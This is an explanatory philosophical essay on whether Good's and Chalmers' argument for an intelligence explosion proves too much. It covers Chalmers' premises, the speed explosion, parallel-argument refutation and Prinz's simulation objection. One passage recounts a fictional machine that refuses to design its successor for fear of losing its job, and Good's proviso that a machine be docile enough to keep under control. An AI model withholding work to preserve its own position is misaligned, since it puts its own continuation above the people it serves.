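# Does the argument for an intelligence explosion prove too much?

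## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a hypothetical rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The argument is that people design machines by thinking, so a machine that could think better than people should design better machines than people do. Those machines should design better ones again, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated it as numbered premises in *The Singularity*, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

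Chalmers' paper drew 26 responses in a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that one of them, by the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012), suggested that if an explosion is likely, it has probably happened already. Philosophers say an argument proves too much when its premises or form would equally establish something false. Whether the argument for an explosion does so depends on exactly what Good and Chalmers claim, including their qualifications.

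### Good's passage of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. (Chalmers' quotation of the passage stops just before that proviso.)

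Good's word "unquestionably" applies only to what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. He was less sure that one would be built, and in his conclusions he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

Good also addressed two doubts that recur in Chalmers' version. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, it was fairly likely that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other doubt came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine for fear of losing its job. Good thought this would not delay progress for long, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

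Good says little about the possibility that a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything more intelligent than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine.

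### Chalmers' premises, with their time limits

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human being. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
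2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which is again within centuries, with perhaps an extra century allowed. He chose these periods to be cautious. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vernor Vinge (the science fiction writer who introduced the word "singularity") had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put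 the probability of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives. For example, people might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interest. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would reduce his conclusion to the claim that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for instance, would make one of his premises false rather than count as a defeater.

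Chalmers also assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system and fits our ordinary judgments reasonably well. He treats intelligence purely as a matter of what a system does, so he can leave aside whether a machine that behaves intelligently really understands or is conscious. A machine that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

### Why believe that there will be AI?

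Chalmers offers two arguments. One relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour. He argues that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. He also argues that people will be able to emulate this machine before long. An emulation would behave roughly as a human does, and because the argument

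measures intelligence by behaviour, the emulation would count as AI.

The other argument is from evolution, which produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight to guide it. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce the same result much faster.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out in the symposium that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Intelligent creatures can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it is to produce. Chalmers thought that this and the complexity of evolutionary history raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. For emulation, he gave what he called a seat-of-the-pants estimate: simulations of individual brain cells and their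 connections by the end of this century, another century for whatever structure is still missing, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

### From AI to AI+

This step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it produces smarter systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, improving that method a little will produce AI+.

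Not every method is extendible. Human reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only closer to the original brain, not more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure. If a method that is not extendible produces human-level AI first, he expects the resulting systems to help people find an extendible one. For example, thousands of emulated brains on fast hardware could work on the problem.

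The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small improvement is enough, because this step of the argument only has to get from the human level to somewhere above it.

### From AI+ to AI++

Here Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a step-by-step proof. Call the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator, who may be a human being, "AI₀". Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as *significantly* more intelligent than another only if the difference is at least δ. Each later machine AIₙ₊₁ is, by definition, a creation of AIₙ that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The proof has three parts:

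- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- Whenever there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If the sequence goes on in this way, it reaches AI++.

The argument is a mathematical induction, like a proof that if one domino falls and every falling domino knocks over the next, they all fall. The δ matters because it sets the same minimum gain for every step. McDermott objected, correctly, that a series of ever smaller increases can go on for ever and still approach a limit. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. But, as Chalmers answered, gains that shrink towards zero eventually fall below δ. The argument is still valid, and someone who expects such gains is rejecting its premise that there will always be an AIₙ₊₁.

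Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis to argue that there should always be an AIₙ₊₁. The thesis is that, within a certain class of systems, a designer that is more intelligent by δ can design systems that are more intelligent by δ. Suppose AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by δ. By the thesis, the best machine AI₁ can design is more intelligent by δ than the best machine AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design a machine that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. The same reasoning then applies to that machine and each one after it. Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, and in 2012 he regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

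He suggests reading δ as a ratio, so that each generation multiplies intelligence by a fixed factor, and treating AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. With a gain of 10% per generation, it then takes 49 generations to pass a hundredfold increase (1.1 to the power 49 is about 107), and with a gain of 50% it takes 12.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Each system of that type must be able to produce a better one of the same type, and people must be able to build the first AI+ of that type. He also gives a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It replaces intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, since better programmers write programs that are better at programming. If other abilities that people care about,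 such as scientific reasoning, rise along with that capacity, they will explode as well.

The premises so far don't determine when AI++ would arrive. If each of the 49 generations takes a year, AI++ arrives 49 years after AI+, which is "within decades", but if each takes ten years, it arrives almost five centuries after. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so the later steps should take much less time than the step from human beings to AI+.

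### The four-year example

In a more dramatic version of the idea, each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed this version in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and Chalmers calls it the speed explosion.

Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first machine takes two calendar years over this. Its successor does the same amount of thinking in one year, the next machine in six months, the next in three. The total time is

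2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

After *n* generations, 4/2ⁿ years remain before the four-year mark. After two generations that is one year, and after ten it is about a day and a half. Infinitely many generations fit before the mark, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite value by then. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity.

Chalmers immediately says that the doubling cannot go on indefinitely if relativity and quantum mechanics are right, or even if energy is merely finite. In the example, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting value only in the 49th generation, and by then a complete design cycle would have to fit into less than a quarter of a microsecond, in which light travels about 67 metres. Chalmers keeps the weaker conclusion that the process might push speed and intelligence as far as physics permits, and he thinks human brains are unlikely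 to be anywhere near that point.

Solomonoff had been similarly cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the number of computer scientists stays the same, and that the rate of improvement grows in proportion to the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members. His equations reach infinity after about 11 years if a year's spending buys machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community at starting prices, and after about 21 years if it buys a hundredth. He added that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down.

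The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are independent. Machines could become faster and faster without becoming more intelligent in Chalmers' sense, and they could become more intelligent at a steady pace. His four premises concern only the intelligence explosion, and they do not require anything to reach infinity.

### Arguments from design and arguments from trends

Solomonoff's calculation begins with a curve, the falling cost of computing. Good's argument does not, and people often mix up the two kinds of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and himself an advocate of the intelligence explosion, complained about this in an essay that sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. The school that he calls "accelerating change", with Kurzweil as its best-known member, holds that technological change feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, typically exponential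 ones. One can therefore extend the curves and read off when AI will arrive. The "intelligence explosion" school follows Good: once technology can improve on the intelligence that produces technology, a loop closes. (The third school, Vinge's "event horizon", holds that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do.)

In their strong forms these views conflict. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace even after machines far more intelligent than people have taken over the research. On Good's view, the old pace should stop being a guide to future progress at that point.

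The two kinds of argument also need different evidence. A trend argument needs a historical record and a reason to think the trend will continue. A design argument needs a reason to think that a better designer can make a still better one, and it could be sound even if no trend were currently upward. It implies nothing about dates without a premise about speed.

Chalmers belongs with Good, since he rejects extrapolating hardware trends to predict when AI will come. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He does rely on past trends in part of his case for the step from AI to AI+. He argues that computing products always go out of date soon after they appear, and he expects the same of the first AI.

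Versions of the argument also differ in how fast the explosion would be. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Chalmers models it as exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Solomonoff and Bostrom use hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, but twenty years with a doubling every two years.

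### Possible, likely, inevitable

Someone who says there "will" be an intelligence explosion might mean that it is possible, likely, or inevitable.

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he had no "knockdown argument that AI++ is possible", although he would be extremely surprised if evolution had happened to come close to the limits of what computation can do. Thorstad argues that growth as unusual as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that showing it is possible and adding a few suggestive considerations is not nearly enough. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

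To show that an explosion is likely, one has to estimate the probability of the premises and of the absence of defeaters. If each of Chalmers' three premises has a 90% probability, given the ones before it, then the conclusion "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" has a probability of about 73%. With a 50% chance of a defeater, the probability that AI++ will arrive by this route drops to about 36%. These figures are illustrative, and Chalmers gives none of his own for the conclusion. He says that there is "at least a prima facie case" that several interesting capacities will explode absent defeaters. He thinks that a contrary motive is the most likely defeater, but that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeater, and that people should take the hypothesis very seriously.

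Some writers claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in the symposium that the laws of physics require a singularity, because only artificial intelligence could steer the universe through the final collapse that he thinks those laws demand. Chalmers discusses a much narrower claim. He suggests an advocate might say that one AI+ that greatly values creating still greater AI+ is enough to overcome a lack of motive, and that an explosion is then inevitable. He allows that this may be right if that system is the first AI+ built. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to hold it in check.

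Good's "unquestionably" is the strongest word in these passages, but it applies only if an ultraintelligent machine is built, which he thought was just more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century. Prinz, too, reads Chalmers as concluding that AI++ is "likely, but not quite inevitable", and adds that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

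## When does "proving too much" refute an argument?

The charge that an argument proves too much is far older than Prinz's objection to Chalmers. *Proving Too Much* (2013), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a short example. Someone claims that you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove God's existence. But it is also impossible to disprove Bigfoot's, so by the same reasoning you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

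How much a "proving too much" objection achieves depends on whether "the same reasoning" means the same premises or only a similar argument about something else. Philosophers have argued over one such objection for almost a thousand years.

### Gaunilo's island

In 1078 Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo’s reply to Anselm*, breaks the proof into steps, roughly as follows:

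1. God is the greatest conceivable being.
2. Suppose that God exists in the mind but not in reality.
3. Existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone.
4. It is conceivable that God exists in reality.
5. So a being greater than God is conceivable.
6. So a being greater than the greatest conceivable being is conceivable. That is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

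Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, replied soon afterwards with a story about a lost island, richer and more excellent than every inhabited country. You understand the description, so the island exists in your mind. It is more excellent to exist in reality as well, so the island must exist, or any real country would be more excellent than it. Gaunilo wrote in *An Answer to Anselm* that if a man offered him this proof in earnest, he would not know which of them was "the greater fool", himself for accepting it or the other man for believing it.

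Juthe (2008) stresses in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that this method refutes an argument without refuting its thesis. Gaunilo, a monk, was not trying to disprove God's existence. If he is right, Anselm's proof gives no reason to believe in God, but God may still exist. Likewise, an intelligence explosion could be coming even if every argument for it so far proves too much.

The island example also doesn't show which step is wrong, which Speaks finds "a bit unsatisfying". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* recounts Bertrand Russell's observation that it is much easier to be persuaded that such proofs are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Gaunilo did suggest that the mistake is to assume that understanding the words "greatest conceivable being" puts such a being in someone's mind, but he needed a further argument for that.

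### The same premises, or only the same form

When nineteenth-century logicians said that an argument proved too much, they mostly meant that its own premises led to something false. Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, quotes several of them, including J. W. Gilbart, who wrote in 1857 of arguments that, followed to all their consequences, would also prove points neither side accepts.

The Bigfoot example becomes a case of this kind once the speaker states the general principle behind it, that nobody may disbelieve in a thing unless they can disprove its existence. Since nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence, the principle implies that nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot. If that conclusion is false, so is the principle. When an argument has more premises, a false conclusion shows only that at least one of them is false, and a defender can choose which to give up.

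Gaunilo's objection is different, because Anselm's premises are about God and imply nothing about islands. Gaunilo built a parallel argument with the same form but a different subject. If its premises are true and its conclusion is false, then that form doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. But an argument can have such a form and still be valid, meaning that its own premises, if true, would guarantee its conclusion. For example, "it is raining, it is cold, therefore it is raining and cold" has the form "P, Q, therefore R", which many invalid arguments share. The argument is valid because its conclusion just combines its premises, and "P, Q, therefore R" leaves that out.

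If the form is valid, the parallel argument must have a false premise, since its conclusion is false. Mizrahi infers that the original argument must have one too, but this doesn't follow from the shared form alone. "All whales are fish, and Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a fish" has a false premise, but "All whales are mammals, and Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a mammal" has the same form and no false premise. The inference works only if the matching premises are either both true or both false. Step 3 of Anselm's proof is also a premise of Gaunilo's, so if step 3 is false, both arguments fail. If the false premise is instead one about islands, Anselm's proof may still be sound.

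Chalmers' argument can be parodied by replacing the machines with teachers who train ever better teachers. Because his argument is valid, the parody weakens it only if the premise that fails for teachers also fails for machines, for the same reason.

### What makes two arguments parallel?

Logical form in the textbook sense is a poor guide to whether two arguments are parallel. Govier (1985) says in *Logical Analogies* that the critic copies the "core" of an argument and varies the rest. Her example comes from the British writer Penelope Leach, who was answering the argument that group care is acceptable for toddlers because they adapt to it. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death will adapt too, and nobody thinks that makes it good for her. The core is the step from "they adapt" to "it is acceptable", which no symbol of formal logic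 captures.

Juthe goes further and argues that two arguments can be parallel without sharing a logical form. His example uses an argument for a moral government of the universe that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated but did not endorse. Its premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what best secures my own happiness, that it is also always what morality requires, and that the two would sometimes conflict without such a government. J. L. Mackie compared this with a general who knows that if the enemy is overwhelmingly strong and he doesn't withdraw, his army will be wiped out. The general insists that he must not lose the army and must not withdraw, and concludes that the enemy isn't overwhelmingly strong.

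Sidgwick's argument is valid, whereas the general's is invalid because things often happen that must not. But both treat a judgment about what it is rational to do as evidence about the facts. Juthe concludes that a parallel can refute a valid argument with apparently true premises by showing that it has a hidden false premise, even if nobody can state that premise. That seems too strong. If Sidgwick's premises were all true, his conclusion would be true even though the general's argument fails. Mackie's comparison better supports the claim that nobody is entitled to both premises about reasons before finding out whether the universe has a moral government.

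Juthe gives a more useful account, in which the strength of such a refutation depends on how clearly the arguments are parallel, how clearly the parallel argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. Nobody believes in Gaunilo's lost island, so the dispute has been over whether his argument is parallel to Anselm's and whether its premises are true.

### Three ways to reply

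The usual reply is to deny that the cases are parallel. Alvin Plantinga defended Anselm this way, as Danielyan recounts in *On behalf of St Anselm*. Plantinga argued that "the greatest conceivable island" is an incoherent idea because the qualities that make an island great have no maximum. An island could always have one more beach, for example. Brian Garrett answered that these qualities, properly understood, do have a maximum. Whoever is right, Plantinga's reply makes Anselm's proof depend on the claim that the qualities that make a *being* great have a maximum, so Anselm's defenders must argue for that too.

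Any two cases differ somehow, so anyone defending the argument has to point to a difference that explains why the reasoning works in one case and fails in the other.

A defender can also accept the supposedly absurd result. Juthe imagines someone who argues that active euthanasia is wrong because nobody can be sure that the patient would not later find life worth living. An opponent points out that the same argument rules out letting a patient die. The person who made the argument can then drop it or conclude that letting patients die is wrong too. Accepting the result is a less attractive response when the result is hard to believe. Nobody would save Anselm's proof by believing in the island, but some people do defend the claim that an intelligence explosion has already begun.

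The remaining option is to weaken a premise so that it no longer covers the counterexample. During a Swedish debate about letting the government monitor people's internet use, a local newspaper asked why most of us lock the lavatory door. We have nothing to hide there but still want privacy, so it is false that people with nothing to hide should not mind surveillance. Juthe considers weakening the premise to say that such people should not mind surveillance as long as it doesn't concern natural needs. He thinks this version is very vulnerable, because someone will ask why private conversation isn't a natural need. A good repair needs a justification other than avoiding the counterexample, and it must leave the premise strong enough to support the original conclusion.

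### Is it evidence that nothing has happened?

Arguments about the future are often meant to show only that their conclusions are likely. Mizrahi allows for this with a weaker reading of the charge of proving too much. Under this reading, if a parallel argument leads to an implausible conclusion, that shows only that the original argument is inconclusive.

Govier gives an example of this less conclusive kind. Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them also began by drinking water. Both arguments lack a comparison with people who never use heroin, who drink water too. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second.

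The same test applies to the observation that no intelligence explosion has happened. If the chance of one had been 5% every year from 1960 to 2025, the probability of seeing none in those 66 years would be 0.95⁶⁶, or about 3%. If the yearly chance had been 0.5%, the probability would be 0.995⁶⁶, or about 72%. The observation therefore favours the lower figure by about 21 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 21 to 1, while someone who began by favouring the higher one by 21 to 1 should now be undecided.

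This is strong evidence, but only because 5% a year is a high chance and 66 years is a long time. After ten quiet years the ratio would have been only 1.6 to 1. The quiet years count much less against Chalmers' "within centuries". A chance of 1% a year adds up to about 95% over three centuries, but still leaves a 52% probability of 66 quiet years, so the evidence favours 0.5% over 1% by only 1.4 to 1.

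Now add a hypothesis on which an explosion was impossible until 2026, because its starting condition (whatever must be true before the first step) was not met, and has a 5% yearly chance from then on. If all three hypotheses begin with equal probability, the quiet years change them like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability of 66 quiet years | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
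| 5% a year since 1960 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5% a year since 1960 | 72% | 41% |
| Impossible until 2026, then 5% a year | 100% | 57% |

The quiet years are not evidence against the late start. They raise its probability, because they count against the other hypotheses. Adding the third hypothesis to the first two raises the chance of an explosion in 2026 from about 0.7% to about 3.2%.

Anyone whose predictions keep failing can say that the period that counts starts today. A third was a generous initial probability for the late start, since 2026 is one of many years in which that period might have started. A probability that high needs independent support, such as an identifiable condition that was missing before and is present now.

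In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He mainly counted from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, and treated each year without AGI as a failed attempt. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that if people first seriously tried to build AGI in 1956, its absence before then isn't very informative.

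Davidson lets each year without AGI slightly lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next. On the version he prefers, if the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, it barely changes after 64 years without AGI, falling to 1 in 364. If it was 1 in 50, about the highest he thinks can be justified, it falls to 1 in 114. He concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

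Davidson's results also depend on what counts as an attempt. With his central assumptions, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted increases in the total time researchers had spent, and 15% when he counted increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. The last two estimates are higher because he expected research time and computing power to grow so fast that the years up to 2036 would contain a disproportionate number of attempts.

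## What did Jesse Prinz object, and how did David Chalmers answer?

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz wrote that Chalmers' argument proves "both too much and too little". He said it proves too much because anyone who accepts the reasoning must also conclude "inductively" that there has already been a singularity, and he thought that this would doom us.

Prinz objected that Chalmers' reasoning implies that an AI++, or superintelligence, already exists. He meant that one may be running our whole world as a computer simulation, so the fact that nobody in 2012 could point to an AI++ isn't enough to refute the reasoning.

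In the *Introduction* to the symposium he edited, Awret (2012) condenses Prinz's paper into a dilemma. Either we are already uploads (minds running on a computer) and the singularity is here, or we are not uploads and the singularity will never come. In Awret's summary, we are doomed either way, although Prinz adds that we have nothing to worry about.

The doom in the second half comes from familiar threats. Chalmers reports Prinz's suggestion that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out before we reach a singularity. This is probably what "too little" refers to, because Chalmers argues only that there will be AI++ absent defeaters, which tells us little about what will happen if a defeater is likely.

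The "too much" half takes more steps:

1. Civilisations like ours reach AI++ unless something stops them.
2. A superintelligence would have reasons to run a great many simulations of people like us.
3. So, counting past, present and future, there are far more simulated people than unsimulated ones.
4. People in a simulation can't tell that they are in one.
5. So we are probably in a simulation, and superintelligent beings made it.
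6. So the singularity already exists, in the simulators' world.
7. If we built AI++ ourselves, it would threaten the simulators.
8. So they will probably destroy us before we build it.

Prinz argues for steps 2 and 4 under the heading "Are We Living in a Simulation?". Chalmers' summary of the paper provides the link between them and the reason for the doom in steps 7 and 8. The word "inductively" in Prinz's opening probably refers to step 5, where he reasons from what is true of most people like us to what is probably true of us. This is unrelated to the mathematical induction in Chalmers' own proof.

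### Bostrom's simulation argument

Chalmers reads Prinz as relying on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003) starts from the prediction that later generations will have enormously powerful computers. They might use these computers to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and they could run a great many. If the simulated people are conscious, most minds like ours could belong to simulated people. In that case, Bostrom argues, it would be rational to think that we are probably simulated.

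The calculation is short. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories that each of those civilisations runs. For every unsimulated history there are then *f* × *N* simulated ones, so

share of histories that are simulated = *fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilisation in 1,000 runs a million simulated histories and the rest run none, *fN* is 1,000 and the simulated share of histories is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If only one civilisation in a million runs any, and it runs just 1,000, *fN* is 0.001 and the share is about 0.1%. If all histories contain roughly the same number of people, the simulated share of people is about the same as the simulated share of histories.

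Bostrom thought *N* could be huge. He estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Such a computer could simulate all those minds in about a millionth of a second. If *N* is that large, *fN* can be small only if *f* is very close to zero.

It could be close to zero because almost no civilisation at our stage lives long enough to get the computers, or because almost none of those that get them want to simulate people like us. If neither is true, we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these three possibilities is true, but he doesn't say which.

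Bostrom needs one more principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that we are. Suppose that x% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, and you know nothing else that bears on whether you carry it. You should then think it x% likely that you do. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to being simulated.

### What Prinz has to add to Chalmers

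Prinz can use Chalmers's argument to attack the first of Bostrom's three possibilities. If the argument for an explosion is good, civilisations like ours get the computers unless there are defeaters. The attack works even if defeaters are common. If 99.9% of civilisations destroy themselves and the remaining 0.1% each simulate a million histories, 99.9% of all histories are still simulated.

Bostrom's middle possibility is harder to rule out. Chalmers' premises are about what intelligent systems can create, and they don't imply anything about what an AI++ would choose to do. If every AI++ finds simulating human beings pointless or wrong, then we are not simulated, and an explosion may still be coming. Awret's version of the dilemma omits this case, so it covers every possibility only if superintelligences do run many simulations. Chalmers grants that they do. He thinks it reasonable to expect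 that superintelligent scientists will run millions of universe simulations at once.

Prinz's argument also requires the simulated people to have experiences, because a character without any inner life isn't one of the people you might turn out to be. Chalmers' argument leaves consciousness aside, so it doesn't provide this premise either. Awret reports that Chalmers leaves wide open whether an upload would be conscious, while suggesting that a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain supports the view that it would.

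Chalmers concludes that there *will be* AI++, which leaves open whether any simulations exist yet. *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, on Bostrom's website, includes the question of whether we might belong to a very early generation, before anyone has made the simulations. We can't settle this by looking at the calendar. Suppose one unsimulated civilisation passes through 2026, and its descendants, in the year 3000, run 1,000 simulations of 2026. People in all 1,001 histories see "2026" on the calendar, but for 1,000 of them the true date, in the simulators' world, is 3000. Someone who replies "it is only 2026, so nobody has run them yet" is assuming that they live in the one unsimulated history.

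Prinz gets from "there will be" to "there already is" because an explosion that is still in one history's future is in the past of any history simulated as a result of it.

Prinz can conclude that we are almost certainly simulated only if Chalmers' argument shows that an explosion is more than fairly plausible. Suppose you know that 1% of civilisations run a million simulated histories each. Then there are 10,000 simulated histories for every real one, and you are almost certainly in a simulated one. Now suppose instead that you think there is a 1% chance that *all* civilisations do this and a 99% chance that none do. Then, by Bostrom's reasoning, your chance of being simulated is only about 1%. If the argument shows only that an explosion is fairly plausible, our position is more like the second case, because the doubt is about whether it is possible or desirable for anybody.

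The philosopher Teruji Thomas has a version of the simulation argument that may close this gap. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "Simulation expectation", he uses the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in worlds like ours, given that we are not simulated. A 1% chance of a million simulations gives an expected ratio of 10,000 to 1, the same as in the first case. If Thomas's argument is sound, Prinz needs an explosion to be only slightly probable. Thomas has to assume that we have no further evidence that changes the odds. The *Summary* gives the analogy of a person whose risk of lung cancer looks like 1 in 15 until a genetic test shows a gene that raises it.

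The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that we do have further evidence. He points out that his experience is rich and coherent, whereas most programs that simulate a person would produce experience that is poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic. Suppose that there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, but that only one simulated person in 1,000 has experiences as orderly as ours. Then the odds that we are simulated are even, rather than 1,000 to 1.

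The natural answer is that anyone who simulates people will want the result to make sense. Schwarz asks why we should assume that anyone is running the simulations, since the computers might have formed by chance. This is a fair question for someone considering every possible simulation, but it has less force against Prinz, whose simulators are superintelligences with reasons for running simulations. If they want to know how civilisations develop, chaotic experiences would be no use to them.

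The astronomer David Kipping put the chance that we live in a simulation at just under one half, far below 99.9%, according to Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*. He started by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, that nobody simulates conscious beings and that somebody does. He then argued that even if somebody does, most realities contain no simulations of their own, because each level has less computing power than the one above. The fact that we haven't made any is therefore only slight evidence that nobody does. Scientific American adds that the odds would change dramatically if people made a simulation with conscious beings in it.

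Chalmers can't use Kipping's starting point, though. Equal weights are for people with no opinion about whether anyone will ever make conscious simulations, and a good argument for an intelligence explosion is a reason to form an opinion. The more convincing Chalmers's argument is, the further the odds move towards Prinz.

### Absurd, or only surprising?

Gaunilo's lost island works as an objection to Anselm because nobody thinks there is such an island. "A superintelligence outside our world is simulating it" is a strange claim, but nobody knows that it is false, and some philosophers take it seriously for other reasons. In the same symposium as Prinz, Dainton (2012) concluded in *On singularities and simulations* that it is possible, or even probable, that we live in such a virtual world, though he didn't offer this as an objection to Chalmers.

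Chalmers writes that he is "not unsympathetic with Bostrom's argument", so in effect he accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion. Accepting it does little harm to his own argument and might even help it. He had admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, but if we are living in a superintelligence's simulation, then AI++ is possible.

The superintelligence in Prinz's step 6 also descends from machines in a different world, so its existence doesn't contradict Chalmers's claim that *our* machines will lead to AI++. Someone could believe that the simulators had an explosion long ago and that we will have one too.

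Accepting that we are simulated does raise a subtler problem about evidence. Chalmers supports his premises with facts about brains, evolution and computers. If we live in a simulation, those are facts about the simulation, and the simulators' world may have quite different physics. So if someone concludes that we are simulated because an intelligence explosion is likely, that conclusion weakens their reason for thinking an explosion is likely. This doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The problem is also smaller if the simulators are recreating their own past, as in Bostrom's example, because then what we learn here holds for them as well.

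The problem gets much worse if the simulation is small. Schwitzgebel (2024) contrasts a simulation of the observable universe, lasting billions of years, with one that contains only you and your immediate surroundings, began five minutes ago and will end in another five. Small simulations need far less computation, so there might be far more of them. But if you are in one, nobody in your world ever studied a brain or built a computer, and you have only false memories of reading about it. That would undermine an argument that starts from the history of technology.

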